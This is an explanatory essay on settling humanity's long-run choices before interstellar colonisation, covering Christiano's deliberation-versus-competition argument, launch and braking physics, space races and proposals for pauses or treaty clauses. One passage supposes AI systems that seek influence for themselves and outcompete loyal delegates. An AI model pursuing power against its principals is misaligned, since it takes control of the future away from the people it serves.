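# Settling humanity's long-run choices before space colonisation: pauses, early bargains and ships that carry the means to decide

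## Why thinking and competing come into conflict when ships can leave

Most public discussion of space colonisation concerns the Moon and Mars, but philosophers who study the very long run are more interested in other stars and galaxies, because nearly all the matter and energy that anyone could ever use is there. A group that claims some of these resources might hold them for billions of years. People have not settled what the resources should be used for: more people, happier people, science, wilderness or something nobody has thought of yet. The question may still be unanswered when the first ships are ready.

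People settle questions of that size slowly, by arguing, reading, changing their minds and raising children who disagree with them. But claiming territory rewards speed, so a group that stops to think may lose stars to a faster rival. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, described the general form of this conflict in a 2021 essay, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. The essay is mostly about AI and hardly mentions space, but a reader brought up colonisation ships in a comment on it, along with four ways of dealing with them.

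### Deliberation, competition, and Alice and Bob

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want. It includes private thought, learning about the world, talking with and learning from other people, resolving disagreements, and finding better ways to do all of this. He uses "competition" to mean striving against others for resources, power or influence. His examples include making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. A peaceful company that outgrows its rivals is competing in this sense, and so is a peaceful space programme. Some activities involve both, especially persuasion, because Bob can learn from what Alice tells him but she can also use it to manipulate him.

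Competition selects for people and communities who can win a fight, for ideologies that spread well, and for handing decisions to whichever AI is available first. Deliberation lets people become who they want to be, hold views they really believe, and defer to an AI only once they trust its judgement above their own. Christiano expected competition to get faster and more complicated over the next hundred years as AI systems replaced human competitors, and feared it would derail deliberation.

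Christiano's running example has two rivals, Alice and Bob, who disagree about what the future should hold and are unsure of their own views. They could pause, and stop competing until they have worked out what they want and settled their differences. The pause would have to cover not just fighting but any economic development that could give one side an advantage later. If Bob kept building power stations during a ceasefire while Alice read philosophy, he would be stronger when it ended. Christiano didn't dismiss the idea, but he thought it uncertain and distant enough that people would want a stopgap.

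Christiano's proposed alternative is decoupling, in which Alice and Bob keep competing but arrange things so that the outcome of their deliberation doesn't depend on how the competition goes. One test is that if the competition had gone the other way, Alice should still reach the same conclusions about what is worth doing, even though she would have more or fewer resources to act on them. A pause passes this test trivially because deliberation finishes before competition starts, so Christiano treats pausing as a special case of decoupling.

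Even without AI, Alice and Bob could manage a weak version of this by competing now and thinking later, or by leaving the thinking to their descendants. But thirty years of fighting Bob would change Alice, so she would no longer be the person who had meant to do the thinking.

### Delegates who compete while their principals think

Trustworthy AI would make it much easier to separate thinking from competing. Alice could have an AI delegate earn money, keep her safe and, if necessary, fight her wars. She doesn't need to tell it what she ultimately wants, because money, factories and security are useful for almost any purpose. Bob could do the same. Both could then deliberate at their own pace, and when Alice has a clearer idea of what she wants, she could tell her delegate to use the influence it has gathered to pursue it.

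This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption from Christiano's earlier work, which holds that Alice's delegate can copy whatever method a rival uses to gain influence. If she starts with a third of the world's resources and her AI is as capable as everyone else's, she should still have roughly a third when she finishes thinking, even if that takes decades. She loses little by staying out of the contest, since any one human's contribution would soon be tiny beside that of the AI systems. But her delegate must also be able to protect her from the competition, which would again affect her thinking if Bob's delegate could reach her with propaganda, threats or poison.

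AI with aims of its own would again tie thinking to competing, more tightly than before. Suppose the systems that compete best are ones that want influence for themselves. Alice and Bob can each refuse to use them and fall behind, or build them and eventually have to compete with their own AI. Either way, the future depends on whatever goals the most capable AI systems happen to have. Christiano argued that how to act under uncertainty and disagreement should have nothing to do with which AI design makes the most money, but in this case the most profitable design would settle how to act.

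Another reader of the essay doubted that even loyal delegates could keep thinking and competing apart. In a strange enough situation, what Alice intends may not be well defined. She doesn't know, and her AI can't infer it with any confidence, so it has to ask her, and she has to deliberate during the contest she was trying to stay out of. Competition also tends to produce such situations, because a good way to beat an opponent is to do something they have never thought about. The reader expected the humans to be drawn into the competition fairly quickly unless something strongly limited it. This seems a serious objection to any plan that runs for long, and the problem is worse when the delegate is too far away to ask her.

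Christiano himself raised a different worry, that decoupling would remove a check on bad deliberation. Under perfect decoupling, the resources people end up with don't depend on how well they deliberate. Alice might decide she doesn't care what happens to her share and never think about it. Bob's community might have such bad habits of reasoning that it reaches insane conclusions and then devotes a galaxy to them. Charlie is careless and, given enough time, will build a dangerous AI or drive himself mad. Competition would normally reduce the influence of all three.

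Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, took this much further in the comments. He suggested that deliberation may have got as far as it did only because of competition. The habits of thought that came out of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and keep up in living standards. Without that pressure, those habits may drift, as fashions in clothing do. Dai thought that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the first figure but would do little about most of the second. On his numbers, giving up that discipline would lose about 5 per cent of the future's potential value,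 though on Dai's the loss could be far larger. Both men were guessing, and there is little evidence that could change either's mind, since no society has ever deliberated for centuries without competitive pressure.

### Lock-in, technological maturity and uploads

Christiano attributed most of his first 10 per cent to people fixing a poor view in place before they could outgrow it. This is an example of lock-in, where some feature of civilisation, such as its values, becomes practically impossible to change. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that recommends delaying superhuman AI until 2040, one commenter imagined religious believers telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and the practice spreading as people copied one another and competed to show their loyalty. Another participant expected only a small share of the universe to go this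 way.

Ownership can also become locked in. The scenario's epilogue gives people tradable claims on the universe, and *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that this would turn today's distribution of wealth into permanent property rights, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. Lock-in could even begin within the solar system. *How to make the future better*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a country or company with a temporary technological lead that grabs unclaimed resources there. It could gain up to a billion times the energy that Earth receives from sunlight, enough to outgrow every rival without using force.

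Technological maturity is the point when nearly all the important technology that is physically possible has been developed. It matters for colonisation because ships built then come close to the best that physics allows, so nobody can wait a few decades and overtake them with a better design. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world would roughly reach this point within 50 to 100 years, and possibly much sooner. He also wanted moral change to continue at a familiar human pace, with people talking, gradually refining their norms and bringing up new generations. If technology matures that soon and moral change stays that slow, people will be able to build nearly the best possible ships well before they know what to do with them.

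An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. Nobody has made one of a human being. Because software needs no air or food and can be copied, an uploaded person could in principle be aboard every ship at once. In an interview with Nick Beckstead, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the science fiction author Charles Stross was highly sceptical about colonising space unless AI or mind uploading advanced radically, but thought that with such advances even interstellar colonisation would be feasible. A related kind of system, a predictive model, forecasts what a person would say or decide without copying their brain.

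### Ships that can never consult each other again

The comment on Christiano's essay starts from unrestrained competition, in which an unclaimed star goes to whoever gets there first and can hold it. If Bob might launch next year, Alice has a reason to launch this year, and Bob knows it. Efficient competition therefore pushes them both to colonise as fast as they can, whether or not they have finished thinking. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that whoever reaches space first gets vast resources with which to impose their values on the rest of it.

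A race of this kind also favours some values over others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a free-for-all could help "locust" value systems, which are devoted only to acquiring and consuming, although it says it is quite unclear how much waste a race would cause. Christiano had earlier made a similar point in passing, that some people may simply want something from Earth to spread through the universe, and they do better if decoupling fails.

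So far this is the same conflict on a larger scale, but distance can also cut off communication. In Alice's arrangement, her delegate gathers influence, she thinks, and then she tells it what she has decided. A delegate on a ship that has gone out of reach can still gather influence, but it can't receive her decision. Alice and Bob also needed each other, because part of deliberation is talking to people who disagree and coming to terms with them. If they leave on separate ships, or if their delegates do and have to make the decisions on board, that conversation may end for good.

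How literally to take "for good" depends on how far the ships go. Two ships that stay inside the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across and held together by gravity, can always exchange messages, though a reply may take tens of thousands of years. Ships that leave for distant galaxies can lose contact permanently, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. On standard estimates, a signal that leaves Earth today can only reach places that are now within roughly 16 billion light-years. Suppose Alice's ship heads for a galaxy 10 billion light-years away and Bob's heads for another at the same distance in the opposite direction. Earth can reach both galaxies, but they are 20 billion light-years apart, so a message sent from one today would never arrive at the other. Alice and Bob could only send messages from those galaxies after arriving billions of years from now,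 when even less of the universe will be within range.

The comment makes one large assumption, defence dominance, meaning that holding a place in space is far easier than taking it. If so, a hasty claim is hard to reverse but also fairly safe. If attack is about as strong as defence, separated groups might also use up the resources in fighting over them, which strengthens the case for some agreement before anyone leaves.

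Direct discussion of this problem is short and informal. The comment and Christiano's first reply each run to a few hundred words. Christiano was broadly optimistic about every option and admitted that he hadn't thought much about the details, because he expected our descendants to have an enormous amount of time to bargain before anyone left the solar system. Andrew Kao suggested in a brief forum post that travellers could use the voyage for the long reflection, a proposed long period of working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Forethought's proposal is more developed, but it mainly concerns how to police colonies after the ships have gone. Most of the case for or against any remedy has to come from other subjects: astronautics for how fast ships can go, bargaining theory for what rivals can agree on and when, and longtermist philosophy, which holds that the far future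 matters a great deal morally, for what is at stake.

The comment lists four remedies:

- Everyone pauses before colonisation begins, so that no ship leaves while people are still deliberating.
- People finish deliberating and bargaining first, and the ships leave with the result.
- Each ship carries what it needs to decide for itself, which could mean uploads or predictive models of its owners, of everyone they might want to consult, or of enough people to work out the bargain that Earth would have struck.
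- The ships go ahead and compete for territory, and their owners on Earth send instructions after them once the deliberation is done, perhaps with a cryptographic signature that the ships will obey.

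## What waiting costs and what leaving first gains

Every year the expansion of the universe carries a few more galaxies permanently out of reach. If everyone on Earth delays colonisation together, those galaxies are most of what they lose, and they are a tiny share of all the galaxies within reach. But if Alice waits and Bob doesn't, he could take every star she wanted.

### A few galaxies a year out of billions

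Stuart Armstrong, who studied these questions at the Future of Humanity Institute, has estimated that humanity loses slightly more than one of the billions of galaxies it could still reach for each year it stays at home. Christiano, in the comments on his essay, guessed that a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. Both figures are fairly close to the result of a more careful calculation. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) put the limit for a signal leaving Earth today at 16.5 billion light-years, and estimated that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it. A signal that leaves next year will fall about one light-year short of that limit. Because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the proportional loss in volume is three times that in radius, or 3 parts in 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year.

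In absolute terms this is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord's count is higher than Armstrong's, probably because Armstrong counted only the bright galaxies in the same space. The two estimates nearly agree when expressed as fractions. Christiano's guess of a billionth is fairly close, at about five times too high.

Longer delays would still lose little. On Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting 100 million years about 2 per cent. The loss becomes serious only at around a billion years, when it reaches roughly 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach. The percentages are much the same for ships at any speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion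 of the universe keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on it.

Ord had already argued in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters, so galaxies moving out of reach give humanity no reason to rush. That seems right if the value of the future is roughly proportional to the resources in it, because the loss from waiting and the gain from choosing better are then shares of the same total. A thousand years of deliberation would lose one part in 5 million of that total. Christiano put the loss from avoidable failures at 10 per cent of the future's value. If deliberation prevented only a tenth of that loss, the gain would be 50,000 times the loss from waiting.

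Waiting also wastes the energy that stars radiate in the meantime. Each year the Sun radiates about one part in 15 trillion of the energy in its mass, far less than the share of galaxies that moves out of reach. Armstrong considers this loss trivial, since an advanced civilisation might extract energy from the mass itself by dropping matter into small black holes. Even if colonists could only use nuclear fusion, the Sun would use up only about one part in 100 billion of the energy they could get from it each year.

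### Why launching is easy and stopping is hard

The losses from waiting also have to be weighed against the gains from better ships. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and his colleague Anders Sandberg asked what it would take to send ships to every galaxy within range. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything in nature and automate any task people can do. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns, so they thought a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid, build a factory and make copies of itself. Their upper limit for the machine's mass was 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design that relied on much more conservative technology. The copies would then travel to the other stars in that galaxy, reaching all of them in two or three rounds of launches.

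The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined building it out of Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power mining equipment, the mined material becomes more collectors, and the extra power speeds up the mining. With a five-year cycle for turning rock into working collectors, Mercury would be used up in 31 years. The swarm would power magnetic guns or lasers that stay in the solar system, so the probes would need no fuel to depart.

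They do need fuel to stop. If a probe brakes with a rocket, its mass at launch has to be

m₀ = m₁ × exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

where m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the speed it has to shed and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. For a fission rocket, u is only about 4 per cent of the speed of light. Stopping from half the speed of light, or 0.5c, then takes about a million times the payload's mass. Stopping from 0.8c doubles the exponent and so squares that ratio, to about a million million. A 30-gram payload would need 32 million tonnes of rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each engine with a speed it could plausibly stop from.

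| Braking engine | Speed | Launch mass | Furthest distance | Galaxies in range | Time to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that all of the swarm's output goes into the launches, and the paper takes its title from the longest time. With the 500-tonne machine, the same jobs would take between about 900 and 11,400 years. That is very short on a galactic timescale, though long by the standards of governments.

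Known physics seems to allow such ships, but nobody has built a self-copying machine of this kind or taken a planet apart. Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were those about rocket efficiency and dust. At 0.99c, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of a grenade, so they allowed 40 probes for each galaxy. If space held ten times as much of the larger dust, even leaving the Local Group would be difficult.

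If they are roughly right, speed matters far more than an early start. Going from 0.5c to 0.99c puts about 35 times as many galaxies in range, while a million-year wait loses 0.02 per cent of them. Armstrong advised taking time to do the research and then travelling very fast. He thought even a million-year wait would be worthwhile for an extra 0.1 per cent of speed. Ord's figures support him, since that much extra speed adds about 0.3 per cent to the volume in range.

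### Racing against another group

Alice can't safely take this advice if Bob is building a launcher. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, modelled two groups that start from the same place at the same time and each try to claim as much of the universe as they can. Both have mature technology and can convert matter entirely into energy. If a group makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the speed works out as

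v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that puts half its resources into probes can launch them at 0.87c. If it puts in a tenth, it gets fewer probes, but they travel at 0.995c.

If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places and uses its extra resources to make them faster. Suppose Alice spends half of her resources on building probes and half on accelerating them, and Bob, who has 1 per cent more than she does, builds the same number. Her probes travel at 0.8660c and his at 0.8689c, so he reaches a star 1,000 light-years away about four years before her. He can do the same at every star she aims for, so a lead of 1 per cent is enough to win them all. This makes the grab for the solar system's resources described in *How to make the future better* more worrying, because whoever came out slightly ahead there could win everything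 outside it as well.

Alice's best reply is to send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets. Bob can match them if he knows which targets she has chosen, so she has to keep her plans secret or choose at random. Dust and radiation would probably stop anyone from going much beyond a certain speed, however much energy they had. Alice's prospects also improve as both groups near that limit, because once they reach it Bob's wealth no longer lets him arrive earlier. Sandberg notes that launching first then becomes more tempting. A group might even send probes that will probably fail, hoping its rival's probes fail too.

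While ships are still improving, the incentives can run the other way. If a ship could leave now at speed v₁, or after a delay of d years at a higher speed v₂, then waiting gets it to a destination L light-years away sooner whenever

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

with speeds as fractions of the speed of light. For a star 100 light-years away, it is worth waiting up to 75 years to travel at 0.8c instead of 0.5c. Over a billion light-years, at speeds near that of light, an improvement of one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait.

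Even selfish rivals have a reason to stay at home while their engineers are progressing rapidly. Sandberg suggests that they might all wait until technological maturity, when the richer group wins. The poorer group can foresee this and may do better by leaving early and in secret. A pause that depends only on the incentive to wait for better ships is fragile, and it ends when the ships stop improving, whether or not anyone has finished thinking about humanity's long-run choices. If Christiano's guess about maturity is right, the ships will stop improving within a century.

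Some groups might leave early for reasons largely unrelated to wealth. Armstrong and Sandberg mention religious groups, enthusiasts for space travel, and utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy lives. An oppressed minority or a criminal gang might want to get so far away that nobody could ever catch it. A government that wanted none of the universe for itself might still send probes everywhere to stop such people from escaping. A defensive launch would look much like an attack to everyone else, which gives them a reason to launch too.

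### When a head start matters

Suppose Bob's ship leaves at 0.95c and Alice spends a million years thinking before hers leaves at 0.99c. If we ignore the expansion of space, she overtakes him after about 24 million light-years, so Bob arrives first only at sites closer than that. The region she loses is six billionths of the volume of a sphere with a radius of 13 billion light-years, which is about as far as a 0.99c ship can go. At the edge of that sphere, she arrives more than 550 million years before Bob.

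Her position is much worse if Bob's ship is as good as hers. The table compares several cases, assuming that sites are evenly spread and that whoever reaches a site first keeps it.

| Bob's speed | Alice's speed | Alice's delay | Distance at which she overtakes | Share of the sphere she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95c | 0.99c | 1 million years | 24 million light-years | 6 billionths |
| 0.99c | 0.9901c | 1,000 years | 10 million light-years | less than a billionth |
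| 0.99c | 0.9901c | 1 million years | 9.8 billion light-years | 43 per cent |
| 0.99c | 0.99c | 10 years | never | every site they both want |

If everyone waited ten years, they would lose one in 500 million galaxies. If only Alice waits, and her rival's ships are as fast as hers, she loses every site they both aim for. Before technological maturity, she can hope to make up the lost time with a better engine, but after it she has almost no way to catch up.

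The last row may overstate the disadvantage of leaving late, because it assumes that identical ships always take the same time. One participant in the exchange with Christiano suggested that arrival times might vary by thousands of years over very long journeys, in which case leaving a few decades late would make little difference. Suppose each ship's arrival time varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1,000 years. Leaving ten years late would reduce Alice's chance of arriving first from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent, and leaving 1,000 years late would reduce it to 24 per cent. On a journey of a billion light-years, average speed would only have to vary by about one part in a million to produce that spread. We don't know whether mature ships would vary even that much. On a journey of 100 light-years, the same proportional variation would change arrival times by less than an hour,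 so a head start of a single day would probably be enough to reach a nearby star first.

Nearby stars are also the ones whose resources Bob can use first. The region within 24 million light-years includes the whole Milky Way and Andromeda, though its loss looks trivial in the first row of the table. After using that region's resources for a million years, Bob could have faster ships than Alice's, or could stop her from launching at all. This seems to be the strongest reason to distrust Armstrong's advice in a competitive world, even for a group that is sure it will eventually have the better engine.

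Sandberg worked through a smaller case in which two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first controls 80 per cent of the solar system's resources and sets off directly at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The second can manage only 0.55c, which would take 361 years, so it first settles the stars around home, gathers their resources and launches a much faster ship from there, which arrives after 214 years. The second group wins only if it gathers resources for between 7 and 40 years, because after that the first group's lead is too great. Armstrong and Sandberg had earlier estimated that bringing a new system into use takes about 40 years, which would use up that whole window. Over longer distances the window is much wider.

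Sandberg thinks the richer group made a serious mistake here, because it could have claimed the nearby stars before going further. A well-advised group would do that, so the contest for the nearest stars would come first. Christiano also thought that speed at the start would matter mainly for claiming nearby stars, if they went to whoever got there first. He expected people to abandon that rule before colonisation began. His tentative best guess was that fast-moving negotiations would produce agreements that let slower groups leave years or decades later without losing much.

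These results depend on Sandberg's assumption that nobody can take what someone else has already claimed, which is an extreme form of defence dominance. He reasons that a defender who can turn matter into energy could destroy the resources instead of surrendering them, leaving the invader worse off than before. That wouldn't deter an attacker who cared about something other than resources, and whether colonists could defend whole systems is a separate question.

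### Whether racing burns up the prize

The race for the stars might use them up as well as determine who gets them. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who land at a star, grow for a while and then launch "seeds" to other stars. Nobody enforces property rights over empty systems, so each one belongs to the first seed to land. Colonies differ in their values, and after enough generations the colonists at the frontier will be descended from those who did whatever it took to move fastest.

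If colonists at the frontier could keep up with it and still grow in number, some of them could give up a little growth for extra speed and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until there is no growth left to give up. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds launched from a star survives to settle another. Each colony has used almost everything it could gather quickly to replace itself once, slightly further out. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind still want to catch up, so few of them stay to build anything lasting.

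Even so, Hanson's colonists don't necessarily leave home as soon as they can. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per light-year, the best strategy is to keep growing at home until local economic growth begins to slow. Colonists who care only about staying at the front would then delay leaving in order to grow, not to deliberate.

Armstrong and Sandberg replied that this process needs many short hops, to allow many generations of selection. In their scheme most ships go straight from home to a distant galaxy, and at most two rounds of launches separate the original civilisation from its furthest colonies. That leaves too few generations for a preference for speed to take over. This is a good reply if one group controls the launches, but if there were several rival groups, those that left first would take most of the territory even without generations of selection. And if ships could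 gather material and copy themselves in flight, selection might resume on the way, although accelerating that material to the ship's speed would take a great deal of energy.

Sandberg also found that reaching high speeds needn't use up much matter. The energy required is large, but the amount of matter within reach grows with the cube of distance, so a group only has to gather from a fairly small region to reach any practical speed limit. The mass of a single solar system could send thousands of tonnes to every star in the reachable universe at about 0.96c. He thought using far more than this would make sense only if so many probes were lost on the way that a group had to send huge numbers of them, or if rivals had reached the speed limit and each kept launching probes in the hope that one of its own would arrive first.

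Two equally matched groups with mature ships would be in that second situation, so Sandberg's result is reassuring about a civilisation that coordinates, but much less so about Alice and Bob. He warned that groups without good ground rules could cause enormous waste once they had lost contact with each other. He also suggested that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of up to 10³⁰, because a colder universe in the far future would let computers do far more with the same energy.

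### Rivals from elsewhere

Ord's estimate of the yearly loss assumes that there are no other civilisations. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) models civilisations that expand in all directions until they meet another civilisation's territory or the limit set by cosmic expansion. A civilisation that starts later can claim less. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), the physicist S. Jay Olson found that any such civilisation detected from Earth would almost certainly restrict humanity's own expansion to some extent. In that case, a higher limit on travel speed would help only up to a point, presumably because the aliens could travel faster too and would already have started. This weakens the case for waiting for better engines.

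Alien rivals would increase what everyone loses by waiting, but perhaps not by much. Suppose they surround humanity on all sides, expand at nearly the speed of light, and would meet human ships about 500 million light-years from Earth. Each year of delay moves that border roughly half a light-year closer and leaves humanity with about one part in 330 million less space. That is 15 times Ord's figure, yet a thousand-year pause would still lose humanity only three parts in a million of that space.

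## Pausing before ships leave

Humanity would lose very little by pausing if everyone kept to it, so most of the debate is about whether anyone could arrange a pause. People would have to agree on what counts as leaving and get every group that could launch a ship to accept the rule. They would also need to detect breaches in time and decide how the pause ends, because a rule that lapses only postpones the race.

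The proposals range in ambition from a clause in a future space treaty, which would change nothing for decades, to keeping everyone near home for a million years while humanity works on moral philosophy.

### Where to draw the line

Present law doesn't impose a pause. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", so no country can annex the Moon or a star. But the treaty doesn't stop anyone from going there, and lawyers disagree about whether it lets companies keep what they dig up. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recounts how a 1979 agreement on the Moon set stricter rules for natural resources and failed to win over the biggest space powers. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since passed laws to encourage private space mining.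 Any country can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice.

In *How to make the future better*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for delaying large-scale use of space until people are better able to decide what to do with it. He would consider outright bans, a requirement that many countries approve each claim, non-binding agreements, or strong norms.

| Where the rule applies | What it would hold back | Who would lose by it now | Main weakness |
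|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | Satellites, orbital factories, solar power stations | Satellite operators, armed forces and their customers | Very costly, and a long way from the problem |
| The rest of the solar system | Asteroid mining, large solar collectors, giant launchers | Mining start-ups and lunar programmes | Has to restrain an industry that grows gradually |
| Other stars | Colonisation ships | Almost nobody | May come too late |

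More than 10,000 satellites were working in low orbit by mid-2025, so a cap there would hurt services that people use every day. A rule for the rest of the solar system would mean giving up little now but a great deal later. MacAskill estimates that leaving the solar system's unclaimed resources alone would lower the limit on industrial growth about a billionfold.

A rule about travel to other stars looks the easiest to get. MacAskill suggests that any new space law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything out there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks someone could propose this without much resistance. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that governments care much less about the distant future than humanity as a whole should, so they can be generous about it and use their votes to show goodwill. But governments that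 give up little by agreeing now may not keep their promise once it requires a real sacrifice.

The clause would also need an exception for science, since the two Voyager probes have already left the region that the solar wind dominates. MacAskill would allow journeys that inspectors had verified as scientific. Verification would be hard if a colonising machine can weigh 30 grams, because it might look much like a small scientific probe from outside. Inspectors would have to open each craft before launch and understand what was inside.

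He also suggests a rule that would take effect only after a trigger. A ban might start only once AI had begun to improve itself explosively, or once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments that think the whole subject is fantasy could easily agree to this, since they would expect the rule never to apply.

The space economy is already about a third of the way to the 1 per cent trigger. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so the threshold is about $1.1 trillion. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion. Ordinary satellite services could supply much of the rest. But if self-copying machinery took hold in space, the trigger would leave very little time. A space economy that starts at 1 per cent of Earth's needs fewer than seven doublings to match it. If it doubled every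 year, diplomats would have less than seven years to bring the ban into force, or less than seven months if it doubled every month.

They might have to work while everything else was changing much faster too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they count races for resources in space among the problems this would bring. People and institutions wouldn't speed up to match, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They therefore want work on a legal framework for property in space to start now, before anyone needs it.

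A simpler reason to start early, as a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast pointed out, is that all humans are still on or just above one planet, and one day they will be too dispersed to coordinate. But delay usually needs wide agreement, and companies want profits from space while governments worry about what their adversaries could do there.

### Whether control of the Sun comes first

A ban on ships to other stars might come too late, because someone may already have won control of the long-run future. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the contest for that control into three stages. First, someone may gain control of Earth through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, someone may gain control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined making out of Mercury. The contest moves to other stars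 only if nobody manages that either. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70 per cent of what happens in the long run and the second about 30 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

His argument about the second stage depends on how suddenly a swarm grows. In the 31-year schedule for taking Mercury apart, 99 per cent of the mining happens in the last four years. Stone calculates that after four years of compounding growth, the first builder would have about 80 times the collecting area it started with. If it had spent $500 million to start, a rival would then need $40 billion to catch up, and might not be able to build that much equipment in time. The leader could also move its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the rival's. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and a group with that much energy could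 probably stop anyone else's ships from leaving.

In Stone's scenario, the winner is an asteroid-mining company that installs solar panels to run its mines, then uses what it mines to make more panels. Every step has a precedent. Space agencies have brought back pieces of asteroids and kept them, American law lets companies do the same, and nobody objects to a spacecraft collecting sunlight while orbiting the Sun.

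One reader asked Stone why a full swarm should take between 20 and 60 years, and he admitted that the range was a personal judgement, informed by a model he hadn't published. The same reader pointed out that machinery that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. A year's head start would then be decisive, so no group with the technology would let a rival have one, and they would all start racing on Earth. Another reader suspected that Earth had enough room for growth for somebody to dominate the world without going to space. Stone accepted that the second stage might not matter very much.

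Someone else argued that nobody could do this in secret. Almost none of the technology exists, and the people working on the separate pieces have little money. Turning their research into a self-copying factory in the asteroid belt would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, too large to hide. Stone himself put the chance of a successful disguise at only about 20 per cent, and didn't think the disguise would last long.

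None of this justifies a pause that applies only to other stars. If growth on Earth decides the contest, it ends even sooner than Stone thinks. The doubts about secrecy do strengthen the case for a rule on industry within the solar system, since a project that large would be visible while others could still stop it. That seems the best of the three places to set the limit, although it would mean giving up far more growth than a ban on starships would.

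### Seeing a launch

Nobody needs a Dyson swarm to send one small ship. The energy needed to bring a craft of mass m up to speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Accelerating a craft to half the speed of light (γ = 1.155) takes about 15 per cent of the energy in its mass. The craft must also carry fuel for braking. With the ideal engine in Sandberg's formulas, which turns its fuel entirely into light, a probe's launch mass is 1.73 times its payload. A 30-gram payload would therefore need 22 grams of fuel, and launching the two together would take 7 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 0.2 terawatt-hours, about as much electricity as Iceland generates in four days.

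Worse brakes make the launch far more demanding. The following figures, for the same payload and speed, combine this formula with the launch masses that Armstrong and Sandberg calculated for more realistic engines.

| Braking engine | Launch mass | Launch energy | Time for a one-gigawatt power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 52 grams | 0.2 TWh | 8 days |
| Antimatter | 79 grams | 0.3 TWh | 13 days |
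| Fusion | 20 kilograms | 78 TWh | 9 years |
| Fission | 31 tonnes | 120,000 TWh | 14,000 years |

These figures assume a launcher that wastes no energy, and they leave out the energy needed to make fuel, which for antimatter would be several times the launch energy. The fission launch would use about four years of the world's present electricity supply. Even so, a group with collectors near Mercury's orbit could gather that energy in a year, allowing for ordinary losses, from an area about the size of Cyprus, a minute fraction of a Dyson swarm. Stone argues that a group that went straight for another star would lose to one that concentrated on the Sun, because the second group could block the first one's laser. But if the first group moved early enough, there might be nobody able to block its laser.

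The launcher might be harder to hide than the energy it uses. A group could store 0.2 terawatt-hours slowly, but it would have to deliver that energy while the probe was still within reach. Accelerating the probe steadily over ten minutes would take more than a terawatt of power, about a third of the world's average electricity supply, and a beam or track that worked over 45 million kilometres. Doing so over a whole day would take only 8 gigawatts, but the launcher would still be pushing the probe well past Neptune. Either launcher would be an enormous engineering project, and its builders would presumably want to test it.

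A launch to the whole reachable universe would be easy to notice, whatever design was used. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that launching fusion-braked probes would take six hours of the Sun's output. That is about 8 × 10³⁰ joules, which today's power stations would need around 75 billion years to generate. Anyone able to do this would first have spent decades dismantling a planet, which others could see.

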